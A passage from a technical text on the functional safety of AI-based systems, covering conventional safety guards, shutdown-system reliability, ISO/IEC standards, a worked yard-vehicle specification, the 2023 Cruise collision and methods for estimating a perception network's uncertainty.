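Automatic emergency braking is a partial solution that needs only radar or a similar sensor and fairly simple rules. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not help at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite a classification of 5.9 million human-driver accidents into 37 categories, but note that only a few responses are possible in the last second, essentially braking or swerving, so a guard may not need to know how the danger arose. That seems right, but the guard still has to detect the danger and choose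 between the responses. If it brakes for harmless objects such as plastic bags, other drivers may run into the car.

Adding more perception systems does not necessarily provide an independent check. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute its changing classifications of the woman partly to how its software combined these sensors. The software prioritized one sensor and then another, so it never determined where she was going. Engineers now have better ways to combine sensors, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure those either.

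The trustworthiness perspective has not solved the problem. Researchers can prove for some networks that small changes in the input will not change the output, but in 2024 these proofs did not scale to the object detector of a self-driving car. Even if they did, they would not show that the output is correct. A network can overlook a crouching worker in an image and in every slightly altered version of it, and still count as robust for that image.

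Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest combining the two perspectives, as nuclear power plants do with conventional software. A plant has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that intervenes when the plant nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target, while the limitation system makes shutdowns less frequent. In a car, one AI system could drive, a second could correct dangerous plans, and conventional emergency functions could provide the assurance. The second AI system would need only modest evidence, since its purpose would be to keep emergency stops rare enough for passengers to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements and consider only the four with a conventional backup guard to be assured.

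This works only if the conventional layer can detect the hazard. It would not protect the lorry driver on the loading dock, because the scanner's field of view passes beneath him, and adding AI systems in front of the scanner would not change that.

### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Rune Winther and Rune Fredriksen of the Institute for Energy Technology in Norway recommend staying as close as possible to the minimal-trust end of this spectrum. Their paper *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025) also argues that making an AI component safe enough to trust can make it less useful. Developers may have to choose a simpler type of model, restrict what it can learn, or discard outputs that break certain rules, and each of these can reduce performance. For instance, a monitor that rejects everything a conventional controller would not have done will also reject the cases in which the AI was right to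 do something different.

They suggest that engineers first ask what the AI is meant to improve, which is often not safety. In a car, AI can make adaptive cruise control smoother, and its errors need not be dangerous if a separate system prevents collisions. In a process plant that already has an independent shutdown system, engineers can add an AI controller for efficiency and keep the old controller as a fallback. The safety argument then only has to show that the new parts cannot interfere with the shutdown system.

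A plant without a separate shutdown system is harder to upgrade. A monitor must detect that the plant is approaching an unsafe state and switch to the old controller in time, and the old controller must be able to bring the plant back to a safe state. Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable for many plants, depending on how fast the plant can change state. A large water tank that fills over several hours leaves plenty of time for the switch, whereas a reactor vessel whose pressure doubles in a second may not.

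Their car example seems too optimistic. They propose that a cable in the road could keep the car in its lane, and that radar or lidar with simple rules could prevent collisions. The cable would work only on roads that have one, and the emergency braking tests suggest that simple rules miss many collisions. The argument is much stronger for process plants, where a conventional sensor can measure a dangerous pressure or temperature directly, without perception.

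Winther and Fredriksen also argue that when a conventional safety function is available, errors in the AI become mainly a reliability problem. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts production but injures nobody. They acknowledge that the AI must not trigger the safety function too often. The acceptable frequency depends on what the engineers assumed when they designed that function.

### What extra demands do to a shutdown system

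Suppose that an AI controller runs a chemical plant and that a conventional shutdown system stops the process if the pressure gets too high. The controller lets this happen 0.5 times a year, or once every two years. The tolerable rate of harm is 0.0001 a year, and every failed shutdown causes harm. The shutdown system may then fail in at most

0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

of demands, or one in 5,000. This is within SIL 3 on the low-demand scale. Suppose that the engineers install a system that just meets this limit and test it once a year.

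An update to the model then raises the number of demands to 5 a year. The low-demand scale applies only up to about one demand a year, so it is no longer valid to divide again, which would give a limit of 0.00002 per demand (SIL 4). At 5 demands a year, a demand will probably occur before the annual test reveals a hidden defect, so the relevant figure is how often such defects arise.

For an annually tested system, the probability of failure per demand is roughly half the yearly rate of dangerous defects. The installed system therefore develops 0.0004 such defects a year. If a demand follows nearly every defect before the next test, the rate of harm is close to 0.0004 a year, or four times the tolerable rate. If demands occur at random, the annual test finds about a fifth of the defects before a demand occurs, and the rate of harm is about 0.00032 a year.

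The installed shutdown system is unchanged and still has about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, but the limit is now about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Both figures are within SIL 3, so an engineer who checked only that the plant needs SIL 3 and has SIL 3 would miss that the system exceeds the limit.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text uses a change in the demand rate as its example of usage level C, so this controller does not qualify for level D. If it also kept learning during operation, it would fall outside the scheme, which restricts level C to components trained beforehand. Winther and Fredriksen, by contrast, consider online learning acceptable when there is an independent safety function. The calculation supports the stricter rule unless something other than the AI limits the number of demands. Winther and Fredriksen's proposed monitor is meant to do this by returning control to the old controller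 before the shutdown system has to act.

A better AI controller could instead tempt engineers to install a less reliable shutdown system. If the controller reduced demands on that system to 0.1 a year, they could calculate that a system failing in one of 1,000 demands was sufficient, and install a cheaper SIL 2 system. Keeping the risk tolerable would then depend on the AI continuing to perform well. In a note on level C, TR 5469 refers to AI that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk, a condition the AI would no longer meet with the cheaper shutdown system.

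If the engineers design for the hourly limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ from the start, they do not need to rely on a particular demand rate, and additional demands would make little difference to the calculated risk. The AI could still drive the pressure up faster than the valves can close, so the engineers also have to limit how quickly it can change the process.

### Standards and official guidance

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements, but ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, that will contain some. ISO/IEC registered part 1, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. According to the German standards body DIN, it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. Engineers will have to use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 contains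 guidance, and part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples. The comment period on part 3's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification appears, engineers who place a network in class II must choose the additional requirements themselves and defend their choice.

In the nuclear industry, the main obstacle to leaving safety decisions to a black box may be the duty to explain them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation holds the operator responsible for explaining how any regulated system works safely, rather than regulating particular technologies. It treats transparency and explainability as prerequisites for a credible safety claim. An operator could meet this requirement fairly easily for a conventional shutdown system that protects an AI-controlled process, but much less easily for a neural network that decides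 when to shut down.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have also published joint principles on AI. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper covers how to manage systems according to the consequences of AI failure and the level of AI autonomy. Considering the consequences of failure brings in the severity of harm, which TR 5469's scheme leaves out. But CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, so an operator cannot use it as permission.

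Regulators are also trying out narrower uses. ONR (2026) completed a seven-month project with industry on AI for computer vision and data classification. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a mock safety case that participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project developed for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. Monitoring can still affect safety, for instance if operators stop checking the instruments, but it is a smaller step than letting AI control a shutdown.

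In 2025, nine cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidance for critical infrastructure operators on using AI in industrial control systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

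CISA and its partners do not rule out every learned component. Their list of possible uses of AI in local controllers includes small, pre-trained models that help maintain a known safe state. The phrase "such as" in their warning also makes it unclear whether the warning applies to an image network like the one in the yard vehicle. For AI in general, they recommend that operators set thresholds at which a plant reverts to conventional automation, and limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They hold people ultimately responsible for functional safety.

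Human involvement suits a maintenance system that recommends replacing a pump within 30 days, because an engineer has time to inspect the pump. The yard vehicle moves too fast for anyone to approve each of its decisions. CISA and its partners warn that problems with AI in active control can escalate before operators notice them. If a person is expected to intervene, the engineers must specify how that person will find out about a problem in time and what they will be able to do.

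## Specifying who can intervene, where, and how fast

The requirement for the yard vehicle should specify the agent that intervenes, the part of the vehicle it acts on, the state the vehicle must reach and the time allowed, because "must be controllable" cannot be tested. For example, the scanner must apply the brakes when an object enters the protective field, and the vehicle, fully loaded and on wet asphalt, must stand still within 2.5 s. A technician can check this by placing a test rod in the field. TS 8200 provides a vocabulary for such requirements, but the engineers have to work out the numbers themselves.

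### The framework of TS 8200

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) sets two conditions for controllability. The system must represent its state to the controller, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions so that its state changes. The yard vehicle's operator therefore needs both a way to tell that the vehicle must stop, such as a live video feed, and commands that reach the brakes.

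A state is a stage of operation, such as "driving", "slowing" or "standing with the brakes on". ISO/IEC recommends choosing states that are meaningful for the system's task, last long enough to test, can be observed by qualified people and can be entered in a defined way. "The network is unsure" would be a poor choice because it may last only a tenth of a second and testers can't reliably produce it.

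Whether a state is safe is separate from whether the system is doing its job. A yard vehicle standing in an empty lane with undelivered goods is safe even though it is failing at its job, while one driving on schedule with a dirty scanner window is unsafe.

The remaining terms describe how a controller changes the state:

| Term | Meaning | Example in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Span of control | The control points available for a specific purpose | Drive and steering, for a remote operator who has to move the vehicle |
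| Disengagement | A controller releases a set of control points | The driving software gives up drive and steering |
| Engagement | A controller takes over a set of control points | The operator takes over drive and steering |
| Transfer of control | The change from one controller to another | The whole handover |
| Cost of control | The resources spent and the effects on the surroundings | Lost time, brake wear, a load that slides forward |
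| Out-of-control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions | The radio link fails while the operator is driving |

A change of state takes time. ISO/IEC distinguishes launching, when the system starts the necessary internal operations, from adaptation, when it adjusts to the effects of the change on its surroundings. In an emergency stop, launching may take a fraction of a second, while the tyres and the load take much longer to settle. A requirement to send the stop command within 0.1 s therefore does not establish when the vehicle will be stationary.

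When a change of state fails, the framework allows the system to return to its original state and then either try again or stay there. This is reasonable for a program that fails to save a file, but not for a vehicle that fails to stop, because the vehicle's original state is driving. The yard specification needs a different rule, such as engaging a separate parking brake if the speed has not begun to fall 0.5 s after the stop command.

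### Uncertain states count as unsafe

ISO/IEC classes uncertain states as unsafe in a note to its definition of an unsafe state, as it did in the 2023 draft. The yard vehicle must therefore stop if signals stop arriving. If the scanner is meant to send the brake controller a signal every 0.05 s and two signals fail to arrive, the controller should brake, even though the lane may well be empty.

The vehicle must also be able to stop when it is out of control and no instruction can reach it. Spring-loaded brakes make this possible. Electric power holds them open, and the springs close them when the power fails.

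But ISO/IEC also accepts that engineers cannot determine all possible outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. If engineers counted every unidentified state of the network as an unsafe state of the vehicle, they could never call the vehicle safe. They can avoid this by defining safety-relevant states using quantities that conventional devices measure. For example, they can define a state as "field clear, speed below 4 m/s, brakes working" and check it without knowing what the network is computing.

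### Choosing the controller

The controller could be another learned program. ISO/IEC mentions that an external agent can use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, for its control logic. An external controller is therefore not necessarily easier to verify than the component it controls.

The available time narrows the choice of who can intervene. Manheim and Homewood argue that control requires either predefined limits or a person's immediate judgement. Fuel injection pumps, for example, work too fast for human oversight, so engineers build the limits into the controls. Such limits are enough on their own only if engineers have formalised every situation in which they must apply. This is feasible for the rule "stop if anything enters the field" but much less so for deciding where to move a vehicle that blocks a fire exit, which a person has time to do.

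*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* lists three requirements for remote human control: a link to a qualified operator, two-way communication and monitoring information. The yard's remote operator needs to see the lane, the vehicle's speed and the state of its brakes, and needs confirmation that each command has taken effect.

Suppose the vehicle has stopped across a fire exit when the alarm sounds. The driving software has to release the drive and steering, and the operator has to take them over and move the vehicle. ISO/IEC notes that a transfer does not apply any control, so the vehicle still blocks the exit after the handover. The time allowed has to cover noticing the problem, handing over and driving away.

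During a transfer, either side may be uncertain who has control. If the software has released the steering while the operator's screen still shows automatic mode, nobody is driving. ISO/IEC allows an engagement to include a confirmation, and the yard engineers should require one and keep the brakes on until it arrives. They should also transfer drive and steering together, so that an interrupted handover cannot leave the two under different controllers.

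In its original proposal for TS 8200, ISO/IEC wanted the transfer to be easy to execute and within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The published introduction describes "reasonable" limits as the ideal. Testers can't measure "reasonable", so the yard specification has to replace it with limits in seconds and metres.

The scanner avoids these problems because it can stop the vehicle without a transfer of control. It always has access to the brakes, whoever is driving, and switching it off is outside the operator's span of control. This seems a good rule for any intervention that must take effect within a few seconds. The section on handing control to a person covers how long people need to take over.

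### Writing the yard specification

The engineers begin by defining the operating domain. They might restrict operation to nearly level paved lanes inside the fence, temperatures above 3 °C, loads up to 800 kg and speeds up to 4 m/s, with only trained staff and lorry drivers on foot. Something or someone has to detect when any of these limits no longer holds. A thermometer can detect cold weather, but the fence and the gatekeeper have to keep children out of the yard.

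They then list the hazardous events and give each one a safe state, a control point, a controller and a time limit. An extract might look like this:

| Hazardous event | Safe state | Control point and controller | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person stands in the lane ahead | Standstill | Brakes; scanner at ankle height | 2.5 s |
| A lorry driver sits on the dock edge, within reach of the load | Standstill short of the driver | Brakes; second scanner at chest height | 2.5 s |
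| A crate begins to slide | Standstill after gentle braking | Speed control; sensor on the load bed | 5 s |
| Frost is likely | Parked in the depot | Permission to depart; yard supervisor with a thermometer | Before the next trip |
| The vehicle blocks a fire exit during an alarm | Standstill clear of the exit | Drive and steering; remote operator | 60 s |

Two rows of the table conflict if a crate begins to slide just as a person steps into the lane, because one requires gentle braking and the other requires a hard stop. The engineers have to decide which takes priority, presumably the hard stop, and then see whether they can secure the crates better.

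The interventions can themselves cause harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies a hazard analysis method called STPA to AI systems. Analysts who use it ask what happens if a control action does not come, leads to a hazard, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts for the wrong length of time. A stop command for the yard vehicle could go wrong in each of these ways:

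- The scanner does not trigger it because someone has covered the window.
- The hard stop throws a crate at a bystander.
- The command comes when the person is already too close.
- The brakes release before the person has left the lane.

A specification that states only when the vehicle must brake would not cover the last of these, so it must also include a condition for driving on.

### The time budget and the stopping distance

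The 2.5 s in the table consist of 0.5 s before the brakes take full effect and 2 s of braking. The engineers might divide the first half second as follows:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects an object in successive sweeps | 0.10 s |
| The stop circuit opens | 0.05 s |
| The brakes build up force | 0.25 s |
| Margin for wear and measurement error | 0.10 s |

These have to be worst-case times. If 0.5 s were only the average, many stops would take longer than planned.

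Let v be the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. To be cautious, the calculation ignores any braking during the delay, so the vehicle covers vt at full speed. It then needs a time of v/a to stop. Its speed falls evenly to zero, so the average speed is v/2 and the braking distance is (v/2)(v/a). The total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

For the yard vehicle at 4 m/s, this gives 2 m + 4 m = 6 m, the length used earlier for the protective field.

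The formula also shows how an added step lengthens the stopping distance. If the network had to trigger the stop and needed 0.5 s to recognise a person in several successive images, compared with the scanner's 0.1 s, the total delay would rise to 0.9 s and the stopping distance to 7.6 m. Any monitor that has to approve a detection before the vehicle brakes also adds delay.

The road surface can matter even more. If ice halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 10 m to stop, which is why the operating domain includes a temperature limit. The engineers should measure the deceleration in the worst conditions they permit, with the heaviest load and worn brakes.

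A protective field of 6 m is enough for a person who stands still. A person who walks towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s covers 4 m in the 2.5 s before it stops, so the field must then reach 10 m. The engineers can extend the field, reduce the vehicle's speed, or accept contact at a low speed that they have shown to be harmless.

At a blind corner, the length of the field does not help because the scanner cannot see around the wall. If a person steps out 3 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 4 m/s, it covers 2 m before the brakes take full effect and is still moving at about 3.5 m/s on impact. Solving the formula for the speed gives

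v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t),

which for 3 m is about 2.6 m/s. The specification therefore needs a lower speed limit at this corner, and an even lower one if the person may be walking towards the vehicle. The section on limiting the learned component's commands describes how a vehicle can enforce such limits as it drives.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the vehicle meets its specification, and validation checks whether a vehicle that meets that specification is suitable for its intended use. TS 8200 has separate clauses on functional and non-functional testing of controllability, and gives examples of how to document the results.

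A functional test of the yard vehicle might check that the scanner stops it when a rod enters the field, and that the operator cannot release the brakes while the rod is there. A non-functional test might measure how long the stop takes with a full load, a low battery or a busy radio channel. Testers should also interrupt a handover halfway through and check that the brakes stay on.

The vehicle could pass all these tests and still be unsafe if the engineers had overlooked the people on the loading dock. Validation therefore has to take place in the real yard, with the people who work there. ISO/IEC also includes retrospective validation, which for the yard vehicle could mean comparing a year of recorded stops with the assumed delays and decelerations, and asking the staff which dangerous situations are missing from the table.

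### When stopping is not safe

The yard specification is fairly simple because standstill is nearly always the right target. Other systems need graded fallbacks, a series of options in which each one takes over if the one before it is unavailable:

| System | Problem with simply stopping | First fallback | Next fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in flight | It needs to keep moving to stay in the air | A simpler controller or a pilot flies to a suitable airport | A landing with whatever controls still work |
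| Car in a tunnel | Other cars may hit it, and it may block an escape route | It drives slowly to the exit or a lay-by | It stops in its lane with warning lights on |
| Ventilator with learned settings | The patient may be unable to breathe without it | Fixed settings chosen by a clinician | An alarm calls staff, who ventilate the patient by hand |

An emergency stop mainly has to work quickly, but engineers must also specify how long each of these fallbacks has to last. A car that continues for 2 km through a tunnel at 50 km/h needs almost two and a half minutes of working steering and perception. An aircraft over an ocean may need its backup controller for three hours. If that controller fails once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance of it failing during those three hours is about 3 in 100,000.

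A last-resort fallback can still provide substantial control. Ladkin shows an MD-11 airliner landing in 1995 under propulsion control, which uses engine thrust in place of the normal flight controls. He also describes NASA experiments in the early 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter, partly aimed at letting the pilot fly with normal control inputs after the loss of some control surfaces. The F-15's adaptive control system used neural networks, so a fallback can itself contain a learned component. Engineers then also need evidence about that component in a damaged aircraft, for which test data are hard to obtain.

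### The minimal risk condition

For road vehicles, the fallback aims to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not complete its trip. At the two highest levels, the automated system has to reach this condition without relying on a driver. It may stop in its lane or first move out of traffic.

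The controllability classes in ISO 26262 rate how well people can react, so the standard offers no ready measure of how well a driverless car can avoid harm. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes to keep the idea of avoiding harm within a bounded time, but to apply it to what the car can do by itself. The paper calls this property transferability.

"Minimal" means the lowest risk available in the circumstances, which may still be high. Stopping in the lane could be the best option on a quiet street but a poor one just beyond a bend on a motorway. The car has to assess its surroundings to decide where to stop, but it may need to stop because it cannot assess them well.

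### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m, reaching roughly 12 km/h, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

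Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent carried out the technical analysis. Their findings came out in January 2024. According to Exponent, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, as it was programmed to do after such impacts. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view, but the software did not track her. The car eventually stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

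In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In its recall report to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Cruise said the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions because it clears the lane for other traffic. Staying put can be dangerous too, and San Francisco's fire department had complained earlier in 2023 about driverless cars that stopped in the way of its crews. Neither response is safe in every case, so the specification has to state what information the car must have before it moves.

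Under TS 8200, the car's state after the first stop would count as unsafe, because the software had not identified what the car had hit. But engineers cannot decide from this classification alone whether the car should move or stay. If they had required it to leave every unsafe state as quickly as possible, it would still have driven towards the kerb.

If a car stays in its lane after a collision when nobody is underneath, it obstructs traffic and another vehicle may run into it, though warning lights reduce that risk. If it moves when somebody is underneath, it will probably injure them further, and that harm can't be undone. On an ordinary city street, this favours staying still after any collision that may have involved a person, until there is positive evidence that the space under the car is clear.

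The extract from the yard specification has no row for the vehicle hitting a person. The engineers could add a pressure-sensitive strip to the bumper that cuts power to the drive on contact. A worker would then have to look under the vehicle and turn a key before it could move again. The remote operator should not be able to restart it, because the forward-facing camera does not show what is underneath. This rule conflicts with the row for the fire exit if the vehicle hits somebody in front of one. A jack beside each exit would let workers lift the vehicle off the person instead of driving it away.

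## Attaching an uncertainty estimate to each output

When low sun shines into the yard vehicle's camera, the network is more likely to miss a person than on an overcast morning. If the vehicle had an estimate of how likely the current output is to be wrong, it could slow down in the glare and otherwise keep its normal speed. Most networks already produce a number that looks like such an estimate, but engineers cannot assume it is accurate.

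### Confidence scores and calibration

Suppose the network has to decide whether part of an image shows a person or a pallet. Its last layer computes a raw score for each label, say 5 for the person and 2 for the pallet. Softmax then raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The confidence score for the person is e⁵/(e⁵ + e²), or about 0.95.

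The 0.95 depends only on the gap between the raw scores, and the formula doesn't check the output against reality. Training tends to widen that gap, because raising the confidence in a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.99 improves the training objective. If both raw scores doubled, the network would give the same answer with a confidence of 0.998. Softmax also has to divide a total of 1 among the available labels, even if none of them fits. A child's scooter is neither a person nor a pallet, but one of those labels may get a confidence close to 1.

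Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of correct outputs, so that about 90 percent of the outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct. To check this, engineers group test outputs by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct outputs. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. For example, if 800 outputs have an average confidence of 0.99 but only 95 percent are correct, and another 200 have an average of 0.70 but only 60 percent are correct, the error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.052.

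A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by the same number T before softmax. Engineers choose T so that the resulting scores fit a set of held-out images as well as possible. With T = 2, the 0.95 in the example becomes 0.82. Scaling adds almost no computation at run time and never changes which label scores highest. But a single number cannot correct both overconfidence in glare and underconfidence on overcast days, and the chosen T only suits conditions like those in the held-out images.

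Calibrated scores can also be useless. If the network is right on 92 percent of images, a score of 0.92 for every image is perfectly calibrated but does not help the vehicle decide when to slow down. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), captures both problems. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, break it down as

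Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability.

The variance depends only on how often the network is wrong. Resolution measures how well the estimates separate easy cases from hard ones, and unreliability measures how poorly calibrated they are. Gerber and colleagues also report how much of the unreliability comes from underestimating the error rate, because that is more dangerous than overestimating it.

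When the network misses a person, it draws no box around them, so there is no confidence score to check. For the yard vehicle, the engineers therefore also need an uncertainty estimate for the output "no person in this part of the lane".

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. If their outputs for an image differ, at least one must be wrong. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) used five networks with the same architecture but different random starting parameters and a different order of training data. Each network outputs an estimate and a variance, which describes the predicted spread of the true value around that estimate.

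Suppose five such networks estimate the distance to a person as 10.8, 11.0, 11.2, 11.4 and 11.6 m, each with a variance of 0.25 m². The ensemble's estimate is the mean, 11.2 m. Its variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their five estimates, or 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33 m². This gives a standard deviation of 0.57 m and a 95 percent interval from about 10.1 to 12.3 m.

For a person in a rain cape, the estimates might be 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 m. The second term then rises to 8 m², and the interval runs from about 6.4 to 17.6 m. The first term represents chance, such as camera noise, and the second represents lack of knowledge.

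The method assumes that the members will disagree where the training data give them little information, but they may not. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) divides a network's error rate into three parts: the gap between the network and the best one with the same architecture, the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier, and the errors that even that classifier would make. Disagreement among members with the same architecture mainly reflects the first part. If the architecture cannot detect a crouching worker at 20 m, all five networks may agree because they all miss the worker. They will also agree about the mechanic under the trailer, because all five learned from the same faulty labels.

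At run time, five networks need five times as much computation as one. If each takes 0.05 s per image and they run one after another, the result arrives 0.2 s later than it would from a single network. At 4 m/s, the vehicle travels another 0.8 m in that time. Running the networks in parallel avoids the delay but requires more hardware.

### Dropout sampling and other Bayesian approximations

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single value. When the training data do not determine a parameter precisely, its distribution is wide, which makes the outputs vary more. Calculating these distributions exactly is infeasible for a large network, so engineers approximate them.

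Dropout sampling is one of the simplest approximations. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Engineers leave dropout on in operation and pass the same image through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random part of the network and gives a slightly different answer. The engineers then combine the answers as they would in an ensemble. Lawal and colleagues used 100 passes per input.

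The method assumes that these random parts differ from one another about as much as networks that the training data supports equally well. There is little reason to expect this, because the spread depends partly on a dropout rate that the engineers choose. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, a 2025 paper on a task other than perception, found calibration errors of 0.104 and 0.130 for the raw intervals in two tests. Adjusting the intervals by conformal prediction, using held-out data, reduced the errors to 0.005 and 0.022.

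Dropout sampling needs memory for only one network, but at 0.05 s each, 100 passes would take 5 s unless the computer can process many at once. The Laplace approximation takes less computation, and engineers can apply it to the last layer of a network after training. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), a 2021 study found it about as well calibrated as an ensemble, with negligible overhead.

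### Conformal prediction

Ensembles and Bayesian approximations come without a guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one, and works with any network:

1. Engineers set aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. For each case, they compute a score for how far the output was from the truth, such as the error in metres.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the error target.
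4. In operation, the system reports every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 999 calibration cases and an error target of 1 percent, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. If that score is 0.8 m and the network estimates a distance of 10 m, the system reports a range of 9.2 to 10.8 m.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is among the lowest 990 is 99 percent. This probability does not depend on how the network works or how accurate it is, although an inaccurate network will have very wide intervals.

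For labels, the score can be 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label. If the threshold is 0.93, the system reports every label with a confidence of at least 0.07. For an image with confidences of 0.88 for "pallet", 0.10 for "person" and 0.02 for "other", the system reports the set "pallet or person", and the vehicle should treat the object as a person.

Each answer requires only one comparison at run time, and most of the effort goes into obtaining labelled data. An error target of 1 percent requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a target of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. With fewer cases, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, and the only valid interval is infinite.

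The 99 percent is an average over all cases, so it can hide failures on crouching people just as an average detection rate can. Engineers can calculate a separate threshold for each group, but they need at least 99 crouching people in the calibration set. The vehicle also has to classify a person as crouching during operation, which is hard if the network has trouble detecting crouching people.

The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Video easily breaks this condition. If engineers film ten workers and divide the frames at random between training and calibration, the calibration frames show people who also appear in the training data, and the measured errors are too small. Lawal and colleagues measured this effect on simulated aircraft engine data. When they divided individual measurements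 at random instead of keeping each engine's data together, coverage (the share of true values inside the intervals) fell by 2 to 6 percentage points on new engines, and by up to 12 points in the worst group. The intervals also became 10 to 30 percent narrower, which made them look more precise although they were less reliable. For the yard, the engineers should keep all images of the same person on the same day together when they divide the data.

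A distribution shift, or difference between the data in operation and the data used for training and testing, breaks exchangeability too. If the calibration images are from summer, the guarantee no longer holds in November when the rain capes come out. Two variants address this:

- Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current inputs. Engineers have to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and the way people's appearance relates to the right answer must stay the same.
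- Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the intervals as true answers arrive during operation. The yard vehicle could get some of these for its distance estimates, because the scanner measures the distance once an object is in range. It would get none for a person who walks away before that.

### The uncertainty wrapper

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed estimating uncertainty outside the network. The wrapper, developed at the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, treats the network as a black box and estimates uncertainty from how often the network has been wrong in similar situations.

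Engineers first choose the failure they care about and the factors that might influence it. For the yard vehicle, the failure is missing a person, and the factors might be glare, rain and distance. A rain sensor can measure rain, or a second network can detect it in the image. The wrapper then learns a decision tree from cases where the engineers know whether the output was right. The tree splits the cases by one factor at a time so that each final group, or leaf, contains cases with a similar chance of error.

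These error rates are too optimistic, because the tree has fitted itself to the same cases. The engineers therefore run a fresh, representative set of cases through the tree and count the errors in each leaf. From the counts they calculate an upper bound that holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence (the later section on remaining risk derives such bounds for tests without failures). An invented tree for the yard might give these results:

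| Leaf | Calibration cases | Missed | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glare, up to 10 m | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.37% |
| No glare, beyond 10 m | 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 1.7% |
| Glare, no rain | 500 | 20 | 4% | 7.5% |
| Glare and rain | 200 | 30 | 15% | 24% |

At run time, the wrapper reads the sensors, finds the matching leaf and reports its bound, which takes a few comparisons. An engineer can read the tree and notice, for example, that rain does not affect the bound when there is no glare. The 99.9 percent confidence level applies to each leaf separately, so the chance that at least one of the four bounds is too low can be as high as 0.4 percent. The bounds also assume that cases are independent, and 200 frames of the same worker would not be independent.

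The distance factor is hard to apply when the vehicle fails to detect a person, because the person's distance is then unknown. The vehicle could calculate one bound for each stretch of the lane, or get the distance from another sensor.

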